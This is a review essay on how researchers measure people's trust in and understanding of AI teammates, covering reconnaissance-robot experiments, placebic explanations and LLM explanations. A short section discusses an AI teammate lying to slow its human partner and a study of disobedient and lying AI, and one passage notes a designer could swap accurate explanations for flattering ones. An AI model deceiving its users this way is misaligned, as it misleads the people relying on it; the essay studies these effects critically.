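The two robots also received nearly equal trust ratings once they stated their confidence, 6.15 for the faulty one and 6.18 for the reliable one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this may look like a problem, since the aim was to calibrate trust rather than to raise it. They answer that the explanations made the faulty robot more useful, which seems reasonable because a scout that gives some warning of its mistakes is more useful than one that gives none.

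But a participant who had diagnosed the fault and marked 1 for both camera items could have scored at most about 6.1 for trust, slightly below the confidence group's average. If the researchers used the full set of items, many people in this group must have rated the broken camera fairly well.

### Trust and perceived understanding rise together

Across participants in the 2016 study, trust and perceived understanding had a correlation of .71, which Wang and colleagues describe as strong. The calculation pools six groups that differ widely on both measures. The group with a faulty robot and no explanation had by far the lowest averages for both, and the six groups' average trust and average perceived understanding have a correlation of about .99. Some of the .71 must come from these differences between groups, so it doesn't establish that people trusted the robot because they understood it.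 The published figures don't show how closely the two ratings were related among people who had the same robot and received the same messages.

Perceived understanding had a much weaker relation to results. Its correlation with mission success was only .18, compared with .34 for trust.

The robot's reliability also affected perceived understanding. In the larger analysis, participants rated their understanding of the reliable robot at 5.98 on average and that of the faulty one at 4.70. Wang and colleagues call this surprising because both robots made decisions in the same way and offered the same kinds of explanation. People whose robot was always right but explained nothing rated their understanding at 5.82 on average, slightly above the 5.71 given by people whose faulty robot reported the readings from all three sensors.

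The first group's answer has some merit, because after 24 correct recommendations they could predict quite well that the next one would also be correct, and predicting a robot is part of understanding it. But the sample item is about the robot's decision-making process, which these participants had heard nothing about.

The confidence statements raise the same doubt. They increased perceived understanding of the faulty robot from 3.66 to 5.51. This was not significantly different from the 5.71 for three sensors. Wang and colleagues find this concerning because the statements did not reveal how the robot worked internally and could not help anyone diagnose or repair it.

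In both papers, Wang and colleagues admit that participants may not have understood the robot as they claimed. They propose testing what participants know about the robot, such as its capabilities, and replacing the single set of gear with a choice between body armour and a suit that protects against chemical weapons. A participant who has worked out that the robot can't see gunmen would pick the armour, so her choice would show what kind of danger she expected.

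### Weak points in the 2016 data

All the participants who received the two more useful messages took part in the second round. Those messages look so good in comparison with the groups that had no explanation or two sensors, but those groups took part in the first round. Anything else that changed between the rounds could have contributed to the difference. Wang and colleagues found no significant differences between the conditions in participants' general readiness to trust or in their attitudes to robots, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out other differences between the rounds.

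The trust scale may have changed between rounds. When Gurney and colleagues reanalysed the data in 2023, they had complete answers to the ability items from only 78 people, close to the 81 who received the more useful messages. If the first round used a shorter version of the scale, the trust scores of 4.31 and 6.15 are not strictly comparable. This would not affect the mission success results, which come from the computer logs.

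Participants also dropped out unevenly across groups. Wang and colleagues excluded people who skipped questions or left the simulation, and all the incomplete entries came from groups whose robot gave explanations. Of the 100 people assigned to the three-sensor and confidence robots, they analysed about 81. If those who left had found the messages tedious or confusing, the remaining ratings would be too favourable.

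For the faulty robot, the loss of participants is too small to explain the results. In its confidence group, 23 of 25 people remained, and in its three-sensor group, 21 of 25 did. If everyone who left had given the lowest possible rating, average trust would be about 5.7 in the confidence group and 5.3 in the three-sensor group, and average perceived understanding would be about 5.1 and 5.0. These averages are all well above the ratings from the group without explanations.

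Those group sizes come from a later paper about the faulty robot. The smaller of the 2016 papers lists them under the reliable robot, apparently because two rows of a table were swapped. When combined, the faulty robot's group averages match its reported overall averages only if it had the larger groups. The counts in that table also add up to 142 people rather than 140.

A more serious slip affects the figures for perceived understanding. Wang and colleagues report averages across both robots of 5.96 for confidence statements and 5.52 for sensor readings. But their breakdown by robot gives 5.51 for the faulty robot with confidence statements and 5.53 for the reliable one, which cannot average to 5.96. The two averages seem to be transposed. In the larger paper, the figures are 5.51 for confidence statements and 5.93 for three sensors, which fits the breakdown. Anyone who relied on the transposed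 figures would wrongly conclude that confidence statements, rather than sensor readings, gave people the strongest feeling of understanding.

### Trust from one mission to the next

Wang, Pynadath and colleagues looked at each mission separately in *The Dynamics of Human-Agent Trust with POMDP-Generated Explanations* (2017), because averages over three missions can't show how trust develops as people get to know a robot. They analysed data from 105 people who had worked with the faulty robot, probably the same people as in the 2016 papers, since the group sizes match. Their practical aim was to find behaviour that a robot could use to infer its teammate's trust without asking.

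Participants who followed the robot's first recommendation in a new mission had reported significantly more trust at the end of the previous mission. This suggests that the ratings measure an attitude that somewhat influences what people do.

The researchers then looked at what people did just before and just after one of the robot's mistakes. People who rejected the wrong recommendation and then accepted the next, correct one ("ignored" then "followed") reported significantly more trust than those with any of the other three patterns, including those who followed both recommendations. Trust did not differ significantly among the other three patterns.

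Correct decisions were also more closely related to trust than compliance was, and the relation grew stronger over time:

| Correlation with trust after the mission | Mission 1 | Mission 2 | Mission 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of recommendations followed | −.01 | .24 | .28 |
| Share of correct decisions | .26 | .35 | .54 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that trust may depend more on a person's understanding of when the robot is right or wrong than on her confidence that it is correct. If so, a high trust rating would be a sign of understanding.

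The correlation in the table could have other explanations. The table pools all four kinds of message, and in the 2016 results the three-sensor and confidence messages went with both better decisions and higher trust. That alone would produce a positive correlation. Success may also have raised trust, because a participant who makes the right decisions survives and finishes her missions, and she may give the robot some of the credit.

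The study didn't test comprehension. Participants rated their own understanding, as before, and the only evidence that they knew when the robot was wrong is that they ignored it at the right moments. They could have done that by following a simple rule about confidence levels, without understanding the explanations.

### Asking which part is broken

In *Is It My Looks?* (2018), Wang, Pynadath and colleagues added a question with a right answer. They asked participants which of the robot's components needed repair and scored each answer 0 or 1. The options included the chemical sensor and the units that process sound and video.

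The participants were 61 students at a military school in the United States. Each completed eight missions of 15 buildings, and the researchers introduced the robot in each mission as a new one. The robot either stated its confidence or gave no explanation, and it looked like either a dog or a conventional robot on wheels. After a mistake, it either said nothing or admitted the error and promised to update its algorithms later. Every participant worked with all eight combinations, in varying order, so the researchers could compare the same people's answers about different robots. This avoids the problem of groups that differ in who took part or dropped out.

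The rules differed slightly from those in 2016. An unprotected teammate who met danger was injured rather than killed, and the team lost three minutes. Putting the gear on took 20 seconds, as did taking it off. The team had to search all 15 buildings in ten minutes, and the robot was wrong about three buildings in every mission.

| | No explanation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the robot's ability (1–7) | 2.99 | 5.07 |
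| Perceived understanding (1–7) | 2.75 | 3.65 |
| Score on the repair question (0–1) | 0.414 | 0.275 |
| Recommendations followed | 89.3% | 78.9% |
| Correct decisions | 69% | 85.1% |

All five differences are statistically significant. When the robot stated its confidence, participants trusted it much more and felt that they understood it better, but fewer of them could name what was wrong with it. The share of correct answers fell from about 41% to about 28%. For this kind of explanation and knowledge, increases in average trust and perceived understanding were not signs of better comprehension.

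The students followed the robot more often when they trusted it less. Wang and colleagues describe the robot without explanations as over-trusted because students followed it 89.3% of the time, although its average trust rating was only 2.99. The students may have followed it because the time limit left them no better option. Wearing the gear in all 15 buildings would take the full ten minutes, so students who had only the robot's verdict couldn't just wear it everywhere to be safe.

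By the earlier formula, students without explanations followed wrong recommendations in (89.3 − 69 + 20)/2, or about 20%, of all cases. Only 20% of the recommendations were wrong, so these students must have followed practically every mistake, and nearly all the recommendations they rejected must have been correct. This is the limit of what is arithmetically possible, so one of the published figures may be slightly off. Students given confidence statements followed only about a third of the mistakes, but they were worse at finding the cause than students without explanations.

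Wang and colleagues suggest that confidence statements made it unnecessary to think about where the recommendations came from, while participants without them had to rely on their experience of the robot and so tried to work out what was wrong with it. Another possibility is that participants learned from the injuries themselves. Meeting gunmen in a building that the robot has called safe is a memorable clue about the camera, and participants without explanations had more of these encounters while unprotected. The experiment doesn't distinguish between the two accounts.

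The test was limited to a single question about one fact, and the confidence statements contained nothing that could help answer it. The students might have done better on a question about when to doubt the robot. It is also unclear which answer counted as correct, because Wang and colleagues describe both the audio and video units as faulty in one place but mention only one faulty sensor in another. Still, this ambiguity would apply to both conditions, so it doesn't explain why scores were lower in one of them.

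The published results are averages for each condition. They don't include the correlation between trust and test scores, so they can't show whether the more trusting students knew less about the robot than the more sceptical ones.

The robot's appearance affected trust only briefly. After the first mission, trust averaged 3.58 for the robot dog and 4.39 for the wheeled robot, but from the second mission on the difference was no longer significant. The researchers had expected people to trust the robot dog more because they trust real dogs, and they suggest that the wheeled robot may have looked better equipped for the job. The promise to learn had no significant effect on any measure. It may have slightly raised trust in the robots that gave no explanation, from 2.86 to 3.13, while trust in the robots that stated their confidence stayed at about 5.1. Participants never worked with the same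 robot again, so they could not see whether it kept its promise.

### A robot that learns

A robot whose policy changes during the mission is harder to understand, because what a teammate learned about it early on may no longer be true. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Human-Robot Teams* (Pynadath, Gurney and Wang, 2022) studied such a robot, which learned by trial and error instead of planning with a POMDP. The robot explained its current policy by representing it as a decision tree.

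In the experiment Gurney and colleagues describe, each participant worked with one of three robots for a single mission of 45 buildings. One robot gave only its decision. Another also explained the decision by giving its path through the tree, in messages about sensor readings much like those of 2016. The third gave the same explanation and also reported what it had learned whenever its policy changed. After an error, it might tell its teammate that it had updated its model and would "give the same recommendation" if its sensors picked up the same readings again.

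All three robots made the same mistakes in the same order. *Comparing Psychometric and Behavioral Predictors of Compliance During Human-AI Interactions* (Gurney, Pynadath and Wang, 2023) reports five mistakes, two deadly and three harmless. Only the messages differed between the groups.

Participants whose robot explained both its decisions and its learning followed significantly more recommendations than either of the other groups, and made significantly more correct decisions. Explaining only the decisions brought no comparable gain. The increase in compliance came mainly from participants being more willing to enter a building without protective gear when the robot called it safe.

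It is uncertain whether the participants had become better judges of the robot. Someone who followed every recommendation would have been right about 40 of the 45 buildings. The 159 people in the 2023 reanalysis were right about 29 on average, so most of them must have rejected many correct recommendations. Anything that makes such people follow more recommendations will usually improve their decisions, whether or not they can tell a good recommendation from a bad one. In the 2016 study, by contrast, the three-sensor and confidence groups made more correct decisions than they would have by following every recommendation.

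Ratings of the robot's ability differed significantly between the three groups, but ratings of its benevolence and integrity did not. Gurney and colleagues report no comprehension scores for the experiment. A test would have been easy to write from the robot's statements about learning. The robot had told its teammate that the same readings would lead to the same recommendation, so the researchers could have shown her readings from earlier in the mission and asked what the robot would recommend now.

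## Why ratings can rise without comprehension

When the reconnaissance robot stated its confidence, participants felt they understood it better, but fewer of them could name its faulty part. Something other than knowledge of the fault must have raised their ratings. Researchers have found several possible causes, one in the reconnaissance data and others in experiments with loan software, a diet app and language models.

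### The teammate's own results

A teammate who finishes a mission unharmed may think better of the robot than one who has died twice, even if the robot gave both the same advice. Gurney and colleagues looked for this effect in data from the 2016 experiment and the later one with a robot that learned. The data suit this purpose because the robot's recommendations were scripted. Any difference in results between people with the same version of the robot therefore came from their own decisions to follow or ignore it.

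To separate a person's results from the robot's behaviour, Gurney and colleagues used a linear regression, which estimates how much a rating changes with one quantity while the others stay the same:

rating = b₀ + b₁ · C + b₂ · F + adjustments for the version of the robot

C is the share of a participant's choices that were correct, and F is the share of recommendations they followed. If people judged the robot only by what it said and did, b₁ should be close to zero. For ratings of benevolence, b₁ was 3.02 in the first experiment and 4.52 in the second, both significantly above zero.

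Those figures are the difference, on the seven-point scale, between getting every choice wrong and getting every choice right. Divided by the number of choices (24 and 45), they come to about 0.13 and 0.10 points of benevolence for each extra correct choice. In the second experiment the robot made five mistakes, so two people who followed the same number of recommendations could differ by up to ten correct choices, or about one point.

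The regression is easier to interpret after some rearranging. A person's correct choices are the right recommendations she followed plus the wrong ones she overrode, so C and F together show how many of each kind she followed. In the second experiment, b₂ for benevolence was −5.21. Each wrong recommendation that a participant followed therefore lowered her predicted rating by (4.52 + 5.21)/45, or about 0.22 points, while each right one changed it by only (4.52 − 5.21)/45, or about −0.02. In other words, people marked the robot down for the mistakes they had acted on. (The same sum for the first experiment gives a loss of 0.17 for a wrong recommendation and a gain of 0.08 for a right one, but b₂ was not significant there, so the split is less certain.)

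Gurney and colleagues regard this as a misuse of irrelevant information, similar to the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to attribute an outcome to someone's character when the situation had more to do with it. Participants may have been a little more reasonable than that. If a robot sends its teammate unprotected into a room of gunmen, she has suffered from its advice, which seems relevant to the benevolence item "looks out for what is important to me". But the robot gave the same advice to a teammate who happened to wear her protective gear. It was no more benevolent toward her, and she knew no more about how it worked.

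The effect on ability ratings, which Wang and colleagues used as their measure of trust, is much harder to establish. In the first experiment, only 78 people had complete answers, and b₁ was 0.12 with a standard error of 1.45, so the data are compatible with a large effect in either direction. In the second, b₁ was 3.03, or about 0.07 points per choice. This coefficient is significant on its own, but including people's choices in the model did not significantly improve its fit to the ability ratings (p = .079). Integrity ratings rose with correct choices in the first experiment but not in the second.

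Nobody assigned participants to succeed or fail, so something else could have affected both their choices and their ratings. For example, a person who came to like the robot early on may have read its messages more carefully and so chosen better. Gurney and colleagues propose an experiment that would keep everyone's performance about the same and vary only their mood.

The other reason applies only to the first experiment. Judging by the number of terms in the model, Gurney and colleagues adjusted for the robot's ability and for the type of message, but not for combinations of the two. Explanations had helped people with the faulty robot and made little difference to people with the reliable one, so b₁ may partly reflect differences between these groups. In the second experiment, the model adjusted for all three groups.

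Even if the bias is real, it is probably too small to explain the 2016 results by itself. Among people with the faulty robot, confidence statements raised the share of correct decisions from 72% to 92% and trust by about 1.8 points. If ability ratings were as sensitive to outcomes as benevolence ratings are, the better decisions would account for only about half a point of that rise.

### Overrating one's grasp of a mechanism

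Ratings of understanding can also be too high, because people tend to think they know how something works until they have to explain it. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described this in 2002 as the illusion of explanatory depth.

*Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later study of the illusion, outlines their procedure. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They rated how well they understood 48 items, such as zippers and can openers, and then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of them work. They then answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. People rated their understanding lower after writing their explanations than before. They overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts (the capitals of countries),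 stories (the plots of films) or procedures (how to cook pasta).

Mechanisms may be special because their parts have parts of their own. Someone who can name a zipper's slider and teeth feels that she knows how it works, even if she has no idea how the slider forces the teeth together. It is also unclear when an explanation of a zipper is complete, whereas people can tell whether they have named a country's capital.

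People may also answer an easier question than the one they read. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who is trying to connect a phone to a wireless speaker and asks, "How does this work?" That person wants to know which button to press, not how radio waves work. The robot's teammate could likewise take "I understand the robot's decision-making process" to mean that she knows how to use the robot. If she has learned to put on her gear whenever the robot's confidence is below 75%, she may agree with the statement.

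In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) tested whether the illusion also affects people who read explanations from software. Participants played private lenders on a fictional website. They saw a table of 16 applicants that showed how likely each was to miss a payment, as predicted by a model that takes a vote among 100 decision trees.

The explanations used Shapley values, a method from game theory that divides credit for a result among the factors that contributed to it. They start from the average risk, which was 32%, and each fact about an applicant raises or lowers that figure until it equals the model's prediction. For one applicant, having three or more dependents lowered the risk by seven percentage points. The table showed these effects by shading the cells red or blue.

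The values add up exactly for each applicant but don't give a rule that someone could apply to the next one. Having three dependents might lower the risk for a person with a good credit history and raise it for a person without one. Participants noticed that facts interacted in this way but often misjudged how much. One decided that the prediction always followed credit history, then came across an exception. Others remembered parts of a pattern, such as that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk, but missed that another fact, such as gender, also had an effect.

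Chromik and colleagues ran the study with 107 people online, nearly all of whom had a university degree, and with 40 people recruited through a university mailing list. A moderator guided the second group by video call. Participants rated their own understanding from 1 to 7 at each stage. A 4 meant they knew roughly how important each fact was compared with the others, and a 7 meant they also knew the exact effects and how the facts interacted.

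| Average rating of own understanding | Online | With a moderator |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions only | 4.33 | (no such stage) |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| After writing down how the model works | 4.61 | 3.95 |
| After taking a test | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.64 | 3.73 |

The test had eight questions. Six asked which of five ranges the model's prediction would fall into for a new applicant, and two asked which of three applicants the model would consider the most or least risky. Someone who guessed would get 1.86 right on average. The online participants averaged 2.66 and the moderated ones 2.85. Both groups beat guessing by about one question or less, so a favourable view of the explanations would be hard to justify from these scores.

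Taking the test hardly changed anyone's rating. Online participants got about two thirds of the questions wrong but still felt that they understood the model as well as before. After seeing their results, 72 of the 107 lowered their rating, and the average fell below where it had been before they read any explanations. The moderated group had started to doubt themselves earlier, when they had to write down how the model worked. Chromik and colleagues think this is because the moderated group made more effort. That group spent an average of 9.8 minutes exploring the explanations, compared with 3.8 minutes online.

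The study has no group that took the test without seeing explanations, so it can't show whether the explanations improved comprehension. It shows only that people rated their understanding too highly after reading them. Some of the final drop may also be due to disappointment. A rating of 4 means only that a lender knows which facts matter most, and a lender could know that and still put several applicants in the wrong range.

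People may also lower their ratings without having discovered a particular gap in their knowledge. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers et al., 2023) found that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also exposes the illusion of understanding. If explaining a zipper makes people less sure that they understand a robot, the lower rating may reflect a general loss of confidence. It would then be no better at separating those who understand the robot from those who don't.

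### Explanations that contain no information

A message can sometimes persuade people just by sounding like an explanation. In an experiment by Ellen Langer and her colleagues, a researcher asked people at a library's copying machine for permission to go first. When the researcher had only five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed if they heard no reason and 94% agreed if the researcher claimed to be in a rush. But 93% also agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which doesn't explain why the researcher should go first.

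Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tried the same idea on a diet app. They asked 30 people with a background in IT to plan meals for a mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. Every version of the app recommended a salad for lunch. Ten people received no explanations. Another ten read "placebic" explanations, which had the form of a reason but no content. For instance, the app requested the mother's age, weight and height "because the algorithm takes them into account". The last ten read that the app would use these details to work out figures such as a minimum calorie intake.

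| Number of people out of ten who | No explanation | Placebic | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| felt they had understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Eiband and colleagues don't test the answers for significance because the groups are so small. A gap as wide as eight against two would arise by chance only about 2% of the time, so the placebic text probably made people feel that they understood more. The gap between eight and six could easily be chance. Four people also strongly agreed that they had understood the real explanations, while nobody strongly agreed that they had understood the placebic ones.

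The placebic text still promised the "best result" from the recommended meal, which could be why some people chose the salad. The app was a mock-up with fixed recommendations and no algorithm for either group to learn about, so even the real explanations described a calculation that never took place.

Eiband and colleagues recommend that researchers compare real explanations with both placebic explanations and no explanation. The reconnaissance experiments did not include a placebic explanation. A placebic robot might say, "I think the café is dangerous because that is the result of my assessment." If this robot received the same ratings for understanding as the one that reported its sensor readings, the content of those readings could not be what raised the ratings.

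Empty explanations don't always persuade people. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest, with the help of an AI's prediction. Some also saw "bogus" explanations, which were plausible but did not reflect how the AI had reached its prediction. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave a bogus explanation than when it gave none, and participants generally favoured their own intuition.

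Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found that a bad explanation can be worse than none. They showed 60 students 40 pictures that a program had labelled as cats or dogs. The program was right 95% of the time for some students and 70% for others. One group saw only the labels. A second group also saw boxes around the features that had supposedly determined each label, such as the animal's eyes, ears and snout. A third group saw boxes around trees in the background or nondescript patches of fur.

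The students then predicted whether the program would label each of 50 new pictures correctly, and estimated its accuracy as a percentage. On both measures, those who had seen the odd boxes thought the program significantly less accurate than those who had seen no boxes, even though the students could easily check every label. The sensible boxes did not raise estimates significantly above those of the group that saw no boxes.

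Nourani and colleagues conclude that people tend not to trust what they don't understand. But the students may have understood the odd boxes. A program that recognises dogs by the trees behind them will probably fail on a picture of a dog on a sofa, so it makes sense to expect more mistakes on new pictures. If so, the students drew a reasonable conclusion from explanations that were all false, because the researchers had drawn the boxes by hand and no program had classified anything.

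Real classifiers do sometimes rely on the background, as Nourani and colleagues point out, so their odd boxes could be the accurate ones. A designer who wanted users to think highly of the program would then have a reason to replace an accurate explanation with one that looks more sensible.

The diet app and the picture program seem to lead to opposite conclusions, but the two studies differ in a way that may explain it. "Because the algorithm takes them into account" gives the reader nothing to disagree with. Everyone knows how to tell a dog from a cat, and most people have an opinion about a song, so they can notice when an explanation looks wrong. The robot's teammate is closer to the user of the diet app, because she has no independent view of how a chemical sensor works. (The outcomes differ as well, since Nourani and colleagues measured perceived accuracy and did not ask for trust ratings.)

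### Fluent explanations from language models

The robot's templates at least take their numbers from its decision model, but a large language model can write a fluent explanation for almost any answer, including a wrong one. Several recent experiments have measured how such explanations affect people's confidence.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) compared a model's answers with and without explanations. Explanations made participants more confident in their final answer and more likely to adopt the model's answer, whether or not it was right. When the model was right and cited no sources, participants who saw an explanation answered 78.2% of questions correctly, more than those who saw none. When the model was wrong, an explanation reduced their accuracy to 17.2%. It also made them less likely to ask a follow-up question, which might have exposed the mistake.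 Afterwards, 28 participants wrote that they had gone against the model's answer when it gave no explanation, which suggests they took an explanation as a sign of quality.

A model's stated confidence can have a similar effect to the robot's. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) measured people's accuracy and confidence before and after they saw a model's answer. Among those who saw only the answer, accuracy rose from 63% to 69% and confidence rose from 67% to 78%. Among those who also saw the model's confidence, accuracy rose from 62% to 70% and confidence rose from 69% to 85%, widening the gap between the two from 6 percentage points to about 15.

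In both experiments people judged the answer to a question, so they could be overconfident about the answer without having any view of how the model worked. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, came closer to measuring understanding of the model. They showed participants a yes-or-no question with the answer given by GPT-4, an older language model, and asked them to predict the model's answer to a slightly different question. If the original question was whether a cheetah could outrun a car, for example, the new one might be about a sports car. Participants made each prediction first without GPT-4's explanation of its original answer and then with it.

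Hong and Roth found that people predicted the model's answers more accurately with explanations than without them. The reasons participants gave for their predictions also suggested that the explanations had helped. Explanations of this kind may not reflect how a model reached its answer, but they can apparently still help people predict what the model will do. Some of the improvement could have come from practice, though, because participants always saw the explanations in the second phase.

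Explanations don't always make people more confident. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared two kinds of explanation with none in an experiment with about 200 people. Participants' average confidence in their decisions was 5.78 out of 7 with one kind, 5.70 with the other and 5.78 without an explanation. Their self-rated reliance on the AI did not differ significantly either. But they were more confident when the AI's certainty was high than when it was low (about 5.9 against 5.6), so a statement of certainty may influence people even when an explanation doesn't.

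The effect may also depend on how people use the explanation. In *Learning Through Dialogue* (2026), people who expressed confusion or asked a language model for help tended to gain confidence if they showed insight during the conversation, and to lose it if they showed little. These results are more favourable because they suggest that confidence grows partly from working through one's own uncertainty. A teammate who only reads the robot's messages has no opportunity to do that.

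### Disobedience and lies

Trust also depends on how a teammate behaves towards people. *I know this looks bad, but I can explain* (Zhang, Flathmann and colleagues, 2024) reports an online experiment with 156 participants about human and AI teammates that had done something questionable. People trusted an AI more if it explained why it had disobeyed an order, but less if it explained why it had lied.

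An AI may have a good reason to disobey, and an explanation can supply it. If the reconnaissance robot refuses to enter a building because its sensors have detected an explosive, its teammate will probably be glad that it disobeyed. A lie is harder to excuse. Suppose the robot calls a safe building dangerous to slow its teammate down, and later admits this to her. She now understands the robot better, but she has good reason to trust it less, because she knows it will mislead her when that suits its goals.

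This is my own illustration of why the two results might differ, and the experiment itself measured trust and perceived effectiveness rather than comprehension.

Participants' gender and ethical outlook also affected how they saw the AI, and neither is a matter of understanding it.

### The case for asking people

Researchers can still ask people whether they trust a robot. Trust is an attitude, as Visser and colleagues stress, and the most direct way to find out about someone's attitude is to ask. A teammate may trust the robot more because she did well on her mission, or because its messages sounded reasonable. That increase is real, and a questionnaire that records it is working correctly. Any fault lies in how she formed the attitude.

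Ratings also matter because attitudes affect whether people use a machine at all. Visser and colleagues cite two 1990s studies of industrial-style automation. In one, people used the automated systems they trusted and did not use the others. In the other, operators did not use the automation when they trusted it less than they trusted themselves. Designers therefore have good reason to care about trust for its own sake, because a robot can't protect anyone if its teammates don't use it, however well they understand it.

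There is also evidence that trust ratings can respond to a system's quality. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019) measured trust by asking people and by recording how often they changed their predictions to match the model's. The experiments varied both the accuracy people were told to expect and the accuracy they saw in practice. According to Nourani and colleagues, the accuracy people observed had a significant effect on their trust. People can observe accuracy without knowing how the model works, so a rating that follows accuracy closely may still contain no information about comprehension.

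The defence is weaker for the other items in the questionnaire. To rate statements about the robot's camera or its concern for its teammate, a person has to judge the robot, and that judgement can be wrong. A teammate who agrees with "I understand the robot's decision-making process" is claiming knowledge she may not have. She knows best whether she feels that she understands, but the online lenders also felt that they understood the model until they saw their scores.

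Trust questionnaires could be more informative. Visser and colleagues argue that distrust is a separate dimension, not just a low level of trust. Someone can have a lot of both, relying on a partner for what it does well while watching closely for harm. A human teammate with this attitude would follow the robot into most buildings but stay alert for gunmen. A single trust score could place her in the middle of the scale, next to someone with no strong feelings about the robot. Separate items about wariness would distinguish the two people, but researchers would still have to ask her which sensor she was wary of and check whether it was the broken one.

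## What following an agent's advice shows about understanding

Researchers can also judge a person's trust in an AI teammate from her actions. Wang and colleagues used compliance with the agent's advice as a behavioural measure of trust alongside their questionnaire. Compliance is recorded in the mission log, so no one has to ask her about it. Other researchers have had a robot estimate a person's trust from her actions while the two work together.

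### Why researchers turned to behaviour

*Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (Cheung, Shih and colleagues, 2025) lists several drawbacks of self-reports: people must recognise their own trust to report it, their answers may be biased, and frequent questions disrupt the task. In the paper's experiment, 30 people used music systems that predicted whether they would like each song, and rated their trust only after every tenth song. A robot that adapts to its teammate needs estimates much more often. Brain and eye measurements are continuous, but the brain measurements require an electrode cap, which few teammates will wear on a mission.

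Several kinds of behaviour can be measured instead of self-reported trust. Wang and colleagues describe earlier studies that counted how often a supervisor took control from a robot or gave control to it. Another measure considered whether giving the robot control was a sensible choice, given its record and the risk. Compliance is simpler to measure because it only requires comparing each recommendation with what the person did.

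Sanneman and Shah recommend combining a trust scale with a behavioural measure such as compliance. The combination can show a mismatch between reported trust and behaviour, as it did with the military students who followed 89% of the advice from a robot they hardly trusted. But it doesn't include a test of what people know.

### A questionnaire against a first decision

Knowing how trusting a teammate is before a mission begins would help a robot. Gurney and colleagues tested a questionnaire that researchers often use to measure this, the Disposition to Trust Inventory. Its 12 statements are about people in general, such as whether most of them keep their promises. Its developers designed it for online shopping and checked it against what people said they would do, not what they did.

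Gurney and colleagues used data from three of the reconnaissance experiments to try to predict how often each person would follow the robot. Their predictors included the questionnaire score and whether the person had followed the robot's first recommendation.

| Difference in later compliance (percentage points) | 2016 experiment (198 people) | Military students (49) | Robot that learned (148) |
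|---|---|---|---|
| For each extra point on the questionnaire | +0.7 (not significant) | +0.4 (not significant) | −5.2 |
| If the person followed the first recommendation | +8.6 | +4.3 | +11.5 |

In the first two datasets, questionnaire scores did not predict how often people followed the robot. In the third, people who reported more trust followed it less, at about two fewer buildings for each additional point on the scale. The scores also did not predict the first decision in any of the three datasets, although the questionnaire's developers had expected them to matter most early on.

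In the experiment with the robot that learned, people's decision just after the robot's first mistake predicted their later compliance better than their very first decision did. Those who still followed the robot after the mistake went on to comply about 19 percentage points more often than those who did not. But this decision and the type of explanation together accounted for only 22% of the variation in later compliance. Among the military students, however, compliance over the whole first mission did not predict compliance in the other seven.

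These results are evidence against using a general questionnaire to predict how someone will treat a particular robot. They are weak evidence about the trust ratings in the earlier experiments, which people gave after working with the robot they were rating. It is also unclear what the early decisions measure, since someone who dislikes risk may put on protective gear in the first building and in most of the others, whatever she thinks of the robot. Gurney and colleagues accept that many things influence past behaviour and that trust may be a minor one.

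### Estimating trust from a person's interventions

*Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024) compared a behavioural estimate of trust with ratings of the same robot. The data came from 33 students who supervised a simulated robot as it collected objects from grocery shelves. Students could let the robot try to pick up an object, or interrupt it and do so themselves with a joystick. The robot succeeded 97% of the time when its path was clear and 75% when there were obstacles. It also sometimes asked for help.

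The researchers treated trust as a hidden state that is either high or low, much as the reconnaissance robot treats danger in a building. They used the logs to estimate how likely each event was to move a student from one state to the other. At the start, the estimated probability of high trust is 0.82. Suppose the robot then fails to collect an object behind an obstacle. A student with high trust keeps it with probability 0.67, and a student with low trust gains high trust with probability 0.12, so the new estimate is

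0.82 × 0.67 + 0.18 × 0.12 ≈ 0.57

If the robot succeeds at the next difficult object, a student with high trust keeps it, and one with low trust regains it with probability 0.64. The estimated probability that the student has high trust rises to 0.57 + 0.43 × 0.64, or about 0.85. If the student interrupts the robot, the model counts the interruption as a bad experience, like a failure.

After each shelf, the students rated their trust from 0 to 10. The researchers had not used these ratings to build the model, but its estimates tended to be higher when the ratings were higher. They fitted a curve to the median estimate for each rating r:

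probability of high trust = 0.885 / (1 + e^(−1.184(r − 2.932)))

Mangalindan and colleagues conclude that their model's hidden state is "isomorphic" to self-reported trust, meaning that the two have the same structure. That seems too strong, because the curve climbs from 0.46 at a rating of 3 to 0.81 at a rating of 5 but is almost flat between 7 (0.878) and 10 (0.885). The hidden state therefore can't be used to distinguish students who trust the robot fairly well from those who trust it completely. No student gave a rating below 3, and the estimates for low trust are uncertain.

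The estimate may also agree with people's ratings simply because it is largely a running summary of the robot's successes and failures, and the ratings probably follow the same record. The estimate is therefore a reasonable measure of trust, but a student can lose confidence after a failure without knowing why the robot failed.

In a second experiment, with 18 people, a robot that asked for help with difficult objects when estimated trust was low achieved a median team score of 84, compared with 69 for a robot that never asked. Some of the gain may have come from asking for help rather than from using the trust estimate, since the experiment did not include a robot that asked without considering trust.

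Behaviour and ratings don't always change together. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) studied a robot that cleared three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. A person could step in whenever the robot reached for something. One version of the robot started with the glass, which was worth the most points. The other started with the bottles to build trust and left the glass until last.

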